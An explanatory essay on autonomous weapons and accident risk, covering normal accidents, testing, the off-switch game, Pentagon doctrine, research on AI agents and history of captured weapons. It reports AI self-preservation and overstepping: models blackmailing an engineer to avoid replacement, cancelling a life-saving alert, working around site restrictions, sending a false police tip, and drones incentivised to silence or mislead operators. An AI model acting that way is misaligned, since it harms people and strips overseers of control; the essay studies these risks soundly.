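The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. His theory of "normal accidents" applies to systems that are both complex, so that parts nobody thought of as connected can affect one another, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone has time to respond. Such accidents may be rare, but they are to be expected over a long enough period.

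The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then opened correctly but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

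Military robots have already had accidents with some of these features. In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California, and while officials worked on the software, another company's drone boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed this and an earlier accident on human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them.

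War makes the coupling tighter because the enemy's machines are part of the system. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Armies have no similar authority that could halt a battle, so Scharre wants a person to approve each attack. *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, an earlier and shorter version of his argument published in Defense One, calls such people "human circuit breakers". In Perrow's terms, the pause for approval loosens the coupling.

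Perrow's theory explains accidents better than it predicts them. It doesn't give an accident rate, and an army that has gone ten years without an accident can't tell whether its system is safe or it has just been lucky. Some organizations have also had far fewer accidents than the theory might suggest. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction, and in the next forty years it lost one more, which had not been through the programme. Scharre admires SUBSAFE but doubts that every army with autonomous weapons could copy it. Copying it is harder with drones that cost a few hundred dollars, because nobody will inspect them as carefully as the Navy inspects a submarine.

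### The case that machines would make fewer mistakes

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin starts from how badly people behave in battle and argues that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who is unsure about a figure in a doorway may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait and move closer, even at the risk of being destroyed. It need not act out of fear, anger or revenge, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person.

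Arkin also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. His example is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them.

This argument is about civilians, but much of it also applies to friendly troops, since a robot that can wait for a better look may spare them too. It applies less to missile defence, where the weapon protects a ship or base full of people and waiting puts them at risk, even if the gun itself is expendable.

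Scharre's think tank, CNAS, has published a version of the opposing case. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces. Human operators made most of those errors. This shows how much room there is for improvement, but it doesn't compare people with machines, because people also made most of the correct identifications. CNAS also points to eight decades of American weapons that home on targets by themselves, beginning with a torpedo in 1943, and calls them effective, reliable and safe. But a person chose the target or group of targets for most of those weapons. CNAS agrees with Scharre that weapons that choose their own targets carry a higher risk of hitting friendly forces.

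After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed a small missile called LOCAAS that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders thought the danger of unintended attacks was too high, especially in larger or longer searches.

Those who favour development reply that testing exists to find such problems. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (War on the Rocks, 2023) argues that unwanted behaviour in a trial is a reason to fix a weapon, and that developers will become less open if every bad result leads to calls to stop. Anduril, the company behind the drone boats' software, responded similarly to reports of its failures. "We do fail … a lot," it wrote, adding that it runs thousands of tests a year (Defence Industry Europe, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X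 tests*).

Arkin and Scharre disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Arkin (2015) supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons until the technology is proven, and wants them used only in narrow missions, alongside soldiers, with a way for people to override them. Scharre expects automation to make weapons more precise and wants a person to approve what they attack. They differ mainly in that Arkin compares how often soldiers and machines make mistakes, while Scharre asks how many mistakes happen at once. A machine could make fewer mistakes than soldiers do but make more of them at the same time. Which measure matters more depends partly on how an army weighs losing a hundred soldiers to friendly fire in one afternoon against losing them over a year. The number of deaths is the same, but losing so many in one afternoon could also lose the battle.

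### What would count as evidence

Arkin would settle the question with a fair comparison of how well machines and soldiers protect civilians, and he has said he would accept a ban if machines cannot do better. Scharre would need to know how large the worst failures are, and he warns against trusting anyone's estimate of a rare disaster. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100, from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The programme ended with two shuttles lost in 135 flights.

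A good test result can mislead. An air-defence weapon that wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft in 1 of every 10,000 encounters is right 99.99 percent of the time, but in a large war with two million encounters it would attack friendly aircraft 200 times. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without an error, and they would still know little about conditions the tests left out.

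A more useful experiment for both sides of the debate would show the same scenes to soldiers and to the software, changing one condition at a time, such as fog, new paint or captured vehicles. Suppose the software's error rate jumps from 0.01 percent to 50 percent under one new pattern of camouflage, while the soldiers' rate rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. If that camouflage is rare in the test, the software would still have the better average. But once the enemy adopted it, every weapon running the software would be wrong about half the time.

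Recent research supports the concern about averages. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, distinguish average accuracy on a benchmark, which measures what a system can do, from reliability, which means performing as intended for a stated time under stated conditions. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which discusses military use, argues that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable, repeatable ways, whereas AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. It therefore recommends much more testing under changed conditions and with inputs chosen to confuse the system.

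In November 2026 the American startup Vals AI tested leading American and Chinese models on drone and satellite images, and they could not reliably tell military from civilian targets. According to Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*, the models often selected civilians, ambulances, and wounded or surrendering soldiers. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose a school in 70 percent of the runs. These results weaken Arkin's hope in the short term, since the models made these errors without fear or anger. However, the models are general-purpose rather than built for weapons, and testing Arkin's hope would also require soldiers' results on the same images. Amodei (2026) refused to supply models for fully autonomous weapons, but wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that such weapons may one day prove critical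 to national defence.

The Pentagon's oversight of its AI projects is thin. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and a careful team should find risks. The uncertainty about monitoring is harder to excuse, because a flaw shared by many weapons may not appear until they are in the field.

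Testing gets harder still when the software is an AI agent that plans, uses tools and remembers. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions that hold less well for such agents. One is that repeated trials are independent samples of the same behaviour. Another is that a test result stays valid until someone changes the system, but an agent's memory can change its behaviour even when the software stays the same. The researchers conclude that testers can still support narrow claims, such as claims about an agent's behaviour within a bounded mission, but not broad claims about the whole system.

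This applies to the planning systems that may soon choose where weapons like the Harpy search, but not to the Harpy itself, which has no such memory. One of the paper's examples is a system that reorders a force's priorities during a battle. The system may have received new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted, and the resulting orders would look the same in either case.

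## The view that a goal-seeking machine could treat its operators as an obstacle

In a conflict of goals, an armed robot would attack its operators because they stood in the way of its objective, and it would not have to hate them to do so. People who worry about this assume that the machine is good at finding ways to reach its objective and that its designers left something important out of that objective.

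The best-known illustration comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. He described a drone that was learning in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It got points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes told it not to strike. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*. In his account, the trainers then took away points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's commands.

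None of this happened, even in simulation. After the story spread, the Air Force denied that it had run any such test. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found no evidence for the original account and could not trace who had devised the thought experiment (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

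The story still circulates as fact. For example, *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, an article on the American military news site Task & Purpose, opens by describing the attack as part of a real simulation and gives the Air Force's denial near the end.

Hamilton maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think it could have happened as described. Both could be right. The logic of the story is sound, but a real drone would need much more than the story mentions to behave that way.

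### What a veto costs the drone

Suppose a drone scores 10 points for each missile site it destroys and nothing for a site it leaves alone, and its operator vetoes 30 percent of the strikes. If the drone obeys, it averages 0.7 × 10 = 7 points per site. If it can escape the veto, it averages 10. The score doesn't depend on why the operator vetoed a strike, so destroying a site beside a hospital earns as many points as destroying one in a desert.

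The trainers in the story respond with a penalty for killing the operator. A penalty of 100 points would be enough on this mission, because escaping the veto gains the drone only 60. On a mission with 50 sites the gain would be 150, and the drone would again score higher by killing the operator. The trainers could raise the penalty to a million points, but the drone would still gain 3 points per site by destroying the tower. If they penalised that as well, it could fly behind a ridge where the radio doesn't reach, or fire before the operator had looked at the picture. The trainers would have to anticipate every way a veto might fail to arrive.

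The story also leaves out what the drone does when it receives no reply. In the Royal Aeronautical Society's original summary, which Willison (2023) quotes, the human gives the final "go/no go". If the weapon stays locked until a "go" arrives, killing the operator cuts the drone's average score from 7 points to zero. Killing the operator can raise the score only if the drone is allowed to fire without a reply, as a supervised autonomous weapon is, or if its software can release the weapon without the required approval.

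When a weapon can fire unless its operator vetoes the strike, its software has an incentive to silence him. Locking the weapon until he approves gives the software an incentive to mislead him instead. The drone can still raise its average from 7 to 10 if he approves the strikes he would otherwise have vetoed, and it might get his approval by sending him a picture that leaves out the hospital.

Designers could also give the drone 10 points for each strike it cancels on command. It would then average 10 points whether or not it obeyed, so it would gain nothing by attacking anyone. But it would also have no reason to keep its radio working. And if the operator could be counted on to refuse a strike on a hospital, proposing one would earn the drone as much as finding a real missile site.

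In reinforcement learning, the method in Hamilton's story, software tries out actions and gradually does more of whatever scored well. To learn to kill its operator this way, the drone would need a simulation in which the operator was an object it could hit and hitting that object stopped the vetoes. It would also have to hit the operator by chance at least once. Few engineers would build such a simulation unless they were testing for this behaviour.

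Scharre, whose work on accidents with autonomous weapons appeared earlier, told DefenseScoop that software trained this way often does surprising things because it follows its instructions literally or finds a flaw in the scoring, but rarely because it has understood its situation and turned on its controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell so that it could never lose. Similarly, a drone with a badly designed score might bomb the same burnt-out launcher repeatedly.

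### The off-switch game

Software that can plan can reason its way to a solution instead of finding one by chance. If it can predict that a person will switch it off, and that it will then fail at its task, it can work out that preventing this would help. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has summed up the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine can reach this conclusion without an instinct for survival.

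*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines conditions under which a machine would leave its off switch alone. It describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

Suppose a strike would be worth +10 to the robot's operator with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, perhaps because the target vehicle may be an ambulance. If the robot strikes without waiting for the operator, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, an operator who knows whether the strike is good or bad will allow it or stop it accordingly, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

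Hamilton's drone also averages 7 when it obeys, and its operator also vetoes 30 percent of its strikes. The two machines differ only in the score each receives for a strike that the operator would have stopped. That score is +10 for Hamilton's drone, so a veto lowers its total, but −20 for the robot in the game, so a veto prevents a loss.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative. Its advantage is the smaller of the average gain from good strikes (here 0.7 × 10 = 7) and the average loss from bad ones (0.3 × 20 = 6), so waiting beats acting at once by 6 points. If the robot is certain that the strike is good, the average loss is zero and so is the advantage.

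The proof depends on the robot treating the operator's decision as information. If the operator vetoed 30 percent of strikes at random, waiting would merely throw away some of the strikes, good and bad alike:

| The robot's choice | Average with an informed operator | Average with random vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for the operator | 7 | 0.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

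Real operators fall between these columns. If an operator makes the wrong decision with the same probability e whether the strike is good or bad, waiting averages 7 − 13e. This is better than acting at once as long as the operator is wrong less than about 46 percent of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

The answer depends heavily on the robot's confidence. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 to the strike being good, acting at once averages 9.7, and waiting is better only if the operator is wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. Many tired operators would be wrong more often than that. The calculation also uses the robot's own estimate, so a robot that is 99 percent sure has the same reason to go ahead whether it is right or mistaken.

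The paper also gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch, because the car's software is the better judge of what the car should do. If a weapon's software rated its operators' judgment as equally poor, it would calculate that they should not have an off switch either.

Delay also affects whether a robot does better by waiting. Suppose half the targets drive away while the operator decides. The unsure robot still does better by waiting, averaging 3.5 compared with 1 if it doesn't wait. For the confident robot, waiting is worth at most 4.95, compared with 9.7 for not waiting. Much of the military case for autonomy is that waiting for a person loses targets, and if designers include that loss in the score, they weaken the incentive to wait.

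The obvious remedy is to make the robot less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an under-confident machine is ineffective. They assume that the robot makes a single decision and can learn about the objective only from the human. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable its off switch, consult that source and decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to people whose reasoning is limited, and finds that a robot dealing with them leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

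For a weapon, the hardest assumption to satisfy may be that the operator is informed, because he may see only what the weapon's own software shows him. The game also assumes that the right person holds the switch, but a weapon that always deferred to its console would also defer to an enemy who had captured the console.

### What a real weapon would need

Much of the software in today's weapons is too simple for any of this to apply. One example is a classifier that finds fuel tanks in images from a drone's camera. Engineers train it on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. In use, it takes in an image and outputs a location and a confidence level. If the operator rejects the target, another part of the system handles the rejection, and the classifier processes the next image in the same way as before. It has no representation of an operator, and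 it isn't pursuing a score that the rejection could lower. A strike may kill a soldier standing beside the tank, but only because he was close to the target.

A conflict of goals requires software that plans toward an objective and has a model of its overseers. To attack them for the reason Hamilton gives, the system would also need some way to affect them or their equipment.

| System | Plans toward an objective | Has a model of its overseers | Has means to act on them |
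|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-tank classifier | No | No | Only through the weapon it guides |
| Harpy | No | No | A warhead, which it aims at any matching radar |
| AI agents that advise commanders | Yes, if capable general-purpose models run them | Probably, for the same reason | Through the information they pass on |
| Hamilton's imaginary drone | Yes | Yes | Missiles |

The drones in Ukraine that steer themselves through the final seconds of an attack belong near the top of the table. No publicly known military system in 2026 has everything that Hamilton's drone had. Most systems that carry explosives cannot reason about people, and no system that can is publicly known to fire weapons.

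A much simpler system could still evade its operators without any information about who they were. For example, engineers might train a drone's route-planning software to reach and destroy targets quickly. The drone might have to wait for approval before attacking, but attack by itself when its radio link drops. Over thousands of simulated missions, routes through valleys with poor reception would produce faster strikes because they avoided that wait, so the software would increasingly select them. It would need only a map and a record of which routes had scored well. Testers could find this fault fairly easily by plotting the routes against radio coverage, but only if they thought to check.

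The United States is trying to field more weapons with autonomous functions, though its plans include little detail about what kind of software will run them. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command was still a proposal in the fall, with a target date of October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders were still setting near-term deadlines two months after Hegseth's announcement. The Army has also ordered faster work on autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and "autonomous fires", which covers artillery and missiles, for fielding by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon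 Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

An autonomous combat vehicle might only drive itself along a road. It matters more whether the Army will let software that plans missions also control the weapons, but this cannot be determined from these announcements.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which sets out how the US armed forces decide what to fire at, gives a better idea of where this may be going. Officials approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Only a 2018 version is public, but Bloomberg reviewed the new one, and NDTV carried its story. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it, and states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

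In the veto example, replacing approval with monitoring makes a large difference. If a human must initiate each strike, a machine that silences its operator scores nothing. If the machine initiates strikes and the human can only interrupt, silencing the operator raises its average score from 7 to 10. The doctrine does not propose software that collects points, and a monitored system with no plan and no model of its operators would be no more likely to turn on them than a Phalanx gun is. But if designers did put goal-seeking software in charge of weapons, monitoring would give it an incentive to interfere with its operators that approval would not.

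Elsewhere, the same document warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also says that AI in targeting needs unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation cannot replace human thinking. The chapter on the future describes what commanders may one day use. The Pentagon's stated position in June was that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

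The Pentagon's planned network of AI agents is closer to use. AI agents are programs that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the network would give commanders better information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". If that is how it works, the agents could not fire weapons themselves, and a conflict of goals would show up in the information they gave the commander. If officers judged an agent by the number of targets it found, it might leave out details that tended to make commanders reject a target.

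AI could also make it harder to mislead a commander. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped more automation would catch mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. That would help most if the checking software had a different supplier and a different objective from the software that proposed the target.

### AI models that acted against instructions

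Unlike the fuel-tank classifier, general-purpose AI models can plan, and they have been trained on a great deal of text about how people behave. Researchers have therefore tested whether such models will act against the people in charge of them.

The most cited experiment is Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment", which tested 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main scenario, in which the model worked at a fictional company and could read the company's email. The messages showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model could accept the replacement or threaten to expose the engineer. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent,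 and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. Most of the models took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. This is fairly close to Hamilton's story, although the means was a cancelled alert rather than a missile.

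The researchers wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and they called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived", so the rates are almost no guide to how often a model would do this in real use. The experiments do show that models from several companies could identify a person as an obstacle and find a way to act against that person without being told to. Shanahan doubted in 2023 that software could behave like Hamilton's drone, and that doubt is now much harder to sustain for general-purpose models.

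Anthropic has since trained its models against this behaviour, and *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in that test. The company mainly attributes the earlier blackmail to its safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chat. That had been enough for models that people talked to, but not for agents that used tools. An army that moves from chatbots to agents could run into the same problem if it relies on safety tests from the chatbot stage.

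Anthropic's training results recall the penalty for killing the operator. When the company trained a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the tests, bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to 3 percent when the examples also included reasoning about ethics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. Anthropic got equally good results from a small set of examples in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, and it expects this training to carry over better to new situations. The company says its audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

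Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises most of the cases as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did very little harm, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

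These incidents fall under different causes in the table. When Claude worked around a restriction to finish a task, it behaved a little like a drone that evades a veto, although the obstacle was a technical limit and no one was attacked. Other cases look more like misunderstandings. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of an online form but submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. The same model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, apparently because it was making up example text. The police marked the tip as spam. Search Engine Journal reports that the model sent it on July 18 and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, a delay that would be unacceptable with a weapon.

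In September, Anthropic assessed more serious incidents that had come to light over the summer and identified two recurring problems. The first was recklessness, which it describes as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The second was a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the model was operating on the real internet. The second may be more worrying for armies, because they train constantly in simulators and exercises. An agent that mistook a live operation for an exercise could recommend a strike on friendly forces even if its goals did not conflict with its operators'.

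The White House responded to the October disclosures by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and to deal with security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

### How far to trust the simulations

Critics of the simulations say researchers can get almost any result they want. In July, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) covered a simulation in which Claude, without being told to, leaked information to stop the release of a dangerous AI model. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that "you can definitely set up these scenarios so that they have a particular outcome". He added that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present language models as very dangerous.

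Many people would approve of the leak. In the off-switch game, a robot that is sure it knows best and doubts its operator's judgment has reason to bypass him, whether its cause is good or bad. An armed robot that blocked an unlawful order might save lives and would be a check on a coup, but its owners would still have a weapon they did not control.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) suggests that some tests make models look worse than they are. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did, and a correct purpose had the opposite effect to a wrong one. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of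 problem-solving may treat a warning as part of the problem to be solved.

This makes it harder to treat the 2025 blackmail rates as predictions. The tests still have some value, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in them also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI also cautions that a model that recognises a test could lead its developers to underestimate the problem as easily as overestimate it. Comparing test results with real use would be harder for weapons, because an army holds many exercises but may rarely use the weapons in combat.

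### Whether a misaligned AI would need armed robots

Someone could take all this evidence seriously and still think that armed robots have little to do with the danger. An AI system clever enough to outwit an army would have easier ways to escape its overseers than shooting them. It could break into computers, persuade or pay people to help it, or blackmail someone. Armed robots need fuel, ammunition and mechanics, and they attract attention.

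The record so far fits this reply. The models in the 2025 study had email accounts. In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload malicious software to a public repository that programmers worldwide rely on. It did not need a weapon to do something its developers considered seriously wrong.

If the reply is correct, keeping a person at every trigger would give less protection than it appears to. A goal-seeking machine that was good at breaking into networks might take over remotely operated weapons through their control links, as a human enemy would. The weapons' own software could be as simple as the fuel-tank classifier, because the goal-seeking machine would be somewhere else.

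But the reply applies mainly to very capable systems. A less capable one that could not escape from its computer might still kill people if someone had already given it a gun and permission to fire. Hamilton's drone needs no money or accomplices, and its plan takes only a few minutes. When a system is armed, it needs less ability for a conflict between its goals and people's to become lethal, and people have much less time to notice the conflict.

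Weapons could also protect a more capable system from people trying to stop it. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. This works only if someone can reach the switch, and a system that controlled armed robots could keep people away from it.

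## How often captured weapons, runaway weapons and armed people have harmed their own side

Long before weapons had data links, enemies captured them and used them against their former owners, some weapons turned back toward the people who had launched them, and some soldiers shot their comrades. An army that buys robots already faces these risks. Robots leave it worse off only if they harm their own side more often than cannons, torpedoes and soldiers do, or do more damage each time.

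### Captured weapons

For centuries, gunners who had to abandon a cannon would spike it by hammering a nail into the touch hole, the narrow channel through which they lit the powder. The enemy could not fire the gun until someone removed the nail. American troops did something similar at Kabul airport in August 2021, when they disabled 78 aircraft before leaving, according to CNN's *US left behind $7 billion of military equipment in Afghanistan* (2022).

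Spiking works only if the owners have time to do it. In June 2014 the Islamic State group overran the Iraqi city of Mosul, and the soldiers defending it fled. Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi later said that Iraq had lost 2,300 Humvees, American light armoured military trucks, in Mosul alone, according to Arab News' *Iraq ‘lost 2,300 Humvee armored vehicles in Mosul’* (2015). Iraq also lost at least 40 American M1A1 tanks to the group, according to We Meant Well's *Iraq Lost 2,300 Humvees (and More!) to IS in Mosul Alone* (2015).

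Islamic State found Toyota Land Cruisers easier to maintain than Humvees, so it turned Humvees into bombs. According to the blog post *anatomy of iraqi car bomb* (2015), a Humvee's armour stopped small-arms fire on the way in, it had plenty of room for explosives, and from a distance Iraqi soldiers could mistake it for one of their own. In May 2015 the group routed Iraqi forces in Ramadi with as many as 30 vehicle bombs, including a bulldozer, a dump truck and an armoured Humvee (Los Angeles Times, *Militants used vehicle bombs to rout Iraqi forces in Ramadi, U.S. says* (2015)). International Business Times reported that a Humvee bomb killed at least 45 people at an army base near Baghdad. According to The Week, two more Humvee bombs, probably captured from the Iraqi army, killed two of its generals outside Ramadi.

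These reports cover only a handful of the 2,300, and there seems to be no count of the rest. They show that a shortage of spare parts protects the former owner less than one might expect, because a truck that only has to make a single trip needs far fewer parts than one that has to patrol for years. The disguise might also work on software, since a classifier trained to treat Humvees as friendly would probably have let these through.

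*Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017), by Conflict Armament Research, covers more than 40,000 items recovered from Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. DW reported that the group looted most of its weapons from the two countries' armies. According to Legion Magazine, 97 percent of the weapons fired Soviet-type ammunition, and the rest, captured from Iraqi forces in 2014, used NATO calibres.

The Taliban took far more in 2021. The Pentagon estimated that $7.1 billion of equipment it had given to Afghan forces stayed in the country. The *Final Report* (2025) of SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, says this equipment now forms the core of the Taliban's security forces. According to the Pentagon report that CNN saw, more than 40,000 of the 96,000 vehicles supplied and more than 300,000 of the 427,300 weapons remained. The weapons figure is uncertain because, as Schroeder (2024)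 found in *Calculable Losses?*, the Pentagon had "low confidence" in one of its main sources and thought the real stocks were smaller. Some American politicians falsely claimed that the Taliban had seized $80 billion of equipment, a figure that included years of training and salaries.

Nearly all of this had belonged to the Afghan government, because American troops removed or destroyed almost everything they had used themselves. The Taliban used some of it against that government in the final offensive, but could no longer do so after the government fell on August 15.

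Conflict Armament Research's *Illicit Weapons in Afghanistan* provides a better measure for the years before the collapse. It covers about 1,600 weapons documented between February 2019 and July 2021, mostly ones that Afghan forces had taken from the Taliban and other armed groups. American-made weapons made up 3 percent of them, or 7 percent excluding copies from local workshops. Kalashnikov ammunition was easy to find and workshops in the region could make the parts, while American rifles were hard to maintain and their parts were scarce. The sample includes only weapons the researchers could reach. The percentages also understate what leaked from government stores, because the United States had bought the Afghans many Soviet-type weapons as well. One captured rifle came from a shipment that Hungary had made to the Afghan police under an American contract.

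Aircraft need more support than rifles. Two weeks before the collapse, the Afghan air force had 162 American-supplied aircraft, 131 of them usable. The Americans disabled 78 aircraft, and Afghan pilots flew dozens more out of the country. Ware reports in *Taliban has learned to use some US helicopters, planes left in Afghanistan* that the Taliban have learned to operate some of what remained. Much of the other equipment depends on maintenance that American contractors used to provide, and the Lead Inspector General for Overseas Contingency Operations expected the vehicles to deteriorate without it.

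Some of the harm from captured weapons has fallen on Pakistan, which never owned them. Sources told the BBC that about half of the roughly one million pieces of equipment the Taliban took have since been lost, sold or smuggled. The militants who hijacked the Jaffar Express, a Pakistani train, carried some American arms from Afghanistan, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by Dawn.

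Captured weapons are most useful to an enemy who already has the same kind. Russia and Ukraine both entered the war in 2022 with tanks from the same Soviet families, so crews knew the controls of the tanks they captured, and much of the ammunition was interchangeable. Photographs document several hundred Russian tanks in Ukrainian hands, but a photograph of a tank being towed does not show whether it fought again. Ukrainian crews paint large markings on the captured tanks they reuse because their own side may otherwise shoot at them.

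The elephants that Rome captured from Carthage at Panormus, in Sicily, in about 250 BC are at the other extreme. There were about 140 of them, mostly without drivers, and the Romans had so little idea how to use them in battle that they killed them in the circus to entertain the public (Weapons and Warfare). A captor would likewise struggle to use a drone that accepts only commands signed with a secret key, but could still remove its explosives and have engineers study it.

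### Elephants, dogs and torpedoes

War elephants also ran back into their own armies. An elephant in pain or panic could stop obeying the driver on its neck and run wherever the way was open, often through the infantry behind it. *Flaubert's elephants* (2007) quotes a translation of the Roman historian Livy's account of the battle of the Metaurus in 207 BC. Livy says each driver carried a carpenter's chisel and a mallet, and if his elephant charged its own side, he killed it by hammering the chisel in where the head joins the neck. He also says the drivers killed more elephants that day than the enemy did.

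Livy wrote about two centuries later, so his account is not a reliable count of deaths. Appian's *Punic Wars* describes a milder remedy at the battle of Zama in 202 BC, where drivers took unmanageable elephants out of the fight. Historians disagree about how much harm runaway elephants did. In one ancient account of a battle in Italy, a Roman officer stabbed the leading elephant with the spike of a standard, it turned into the one behind, and the elephants caused most of the Carthaginian deaths. Sceptics answer that the chisel would have prevented this. But it worked only while the driver was alive and on the elephant's neck, and javelins thrown at elephants would have hit drivers too.

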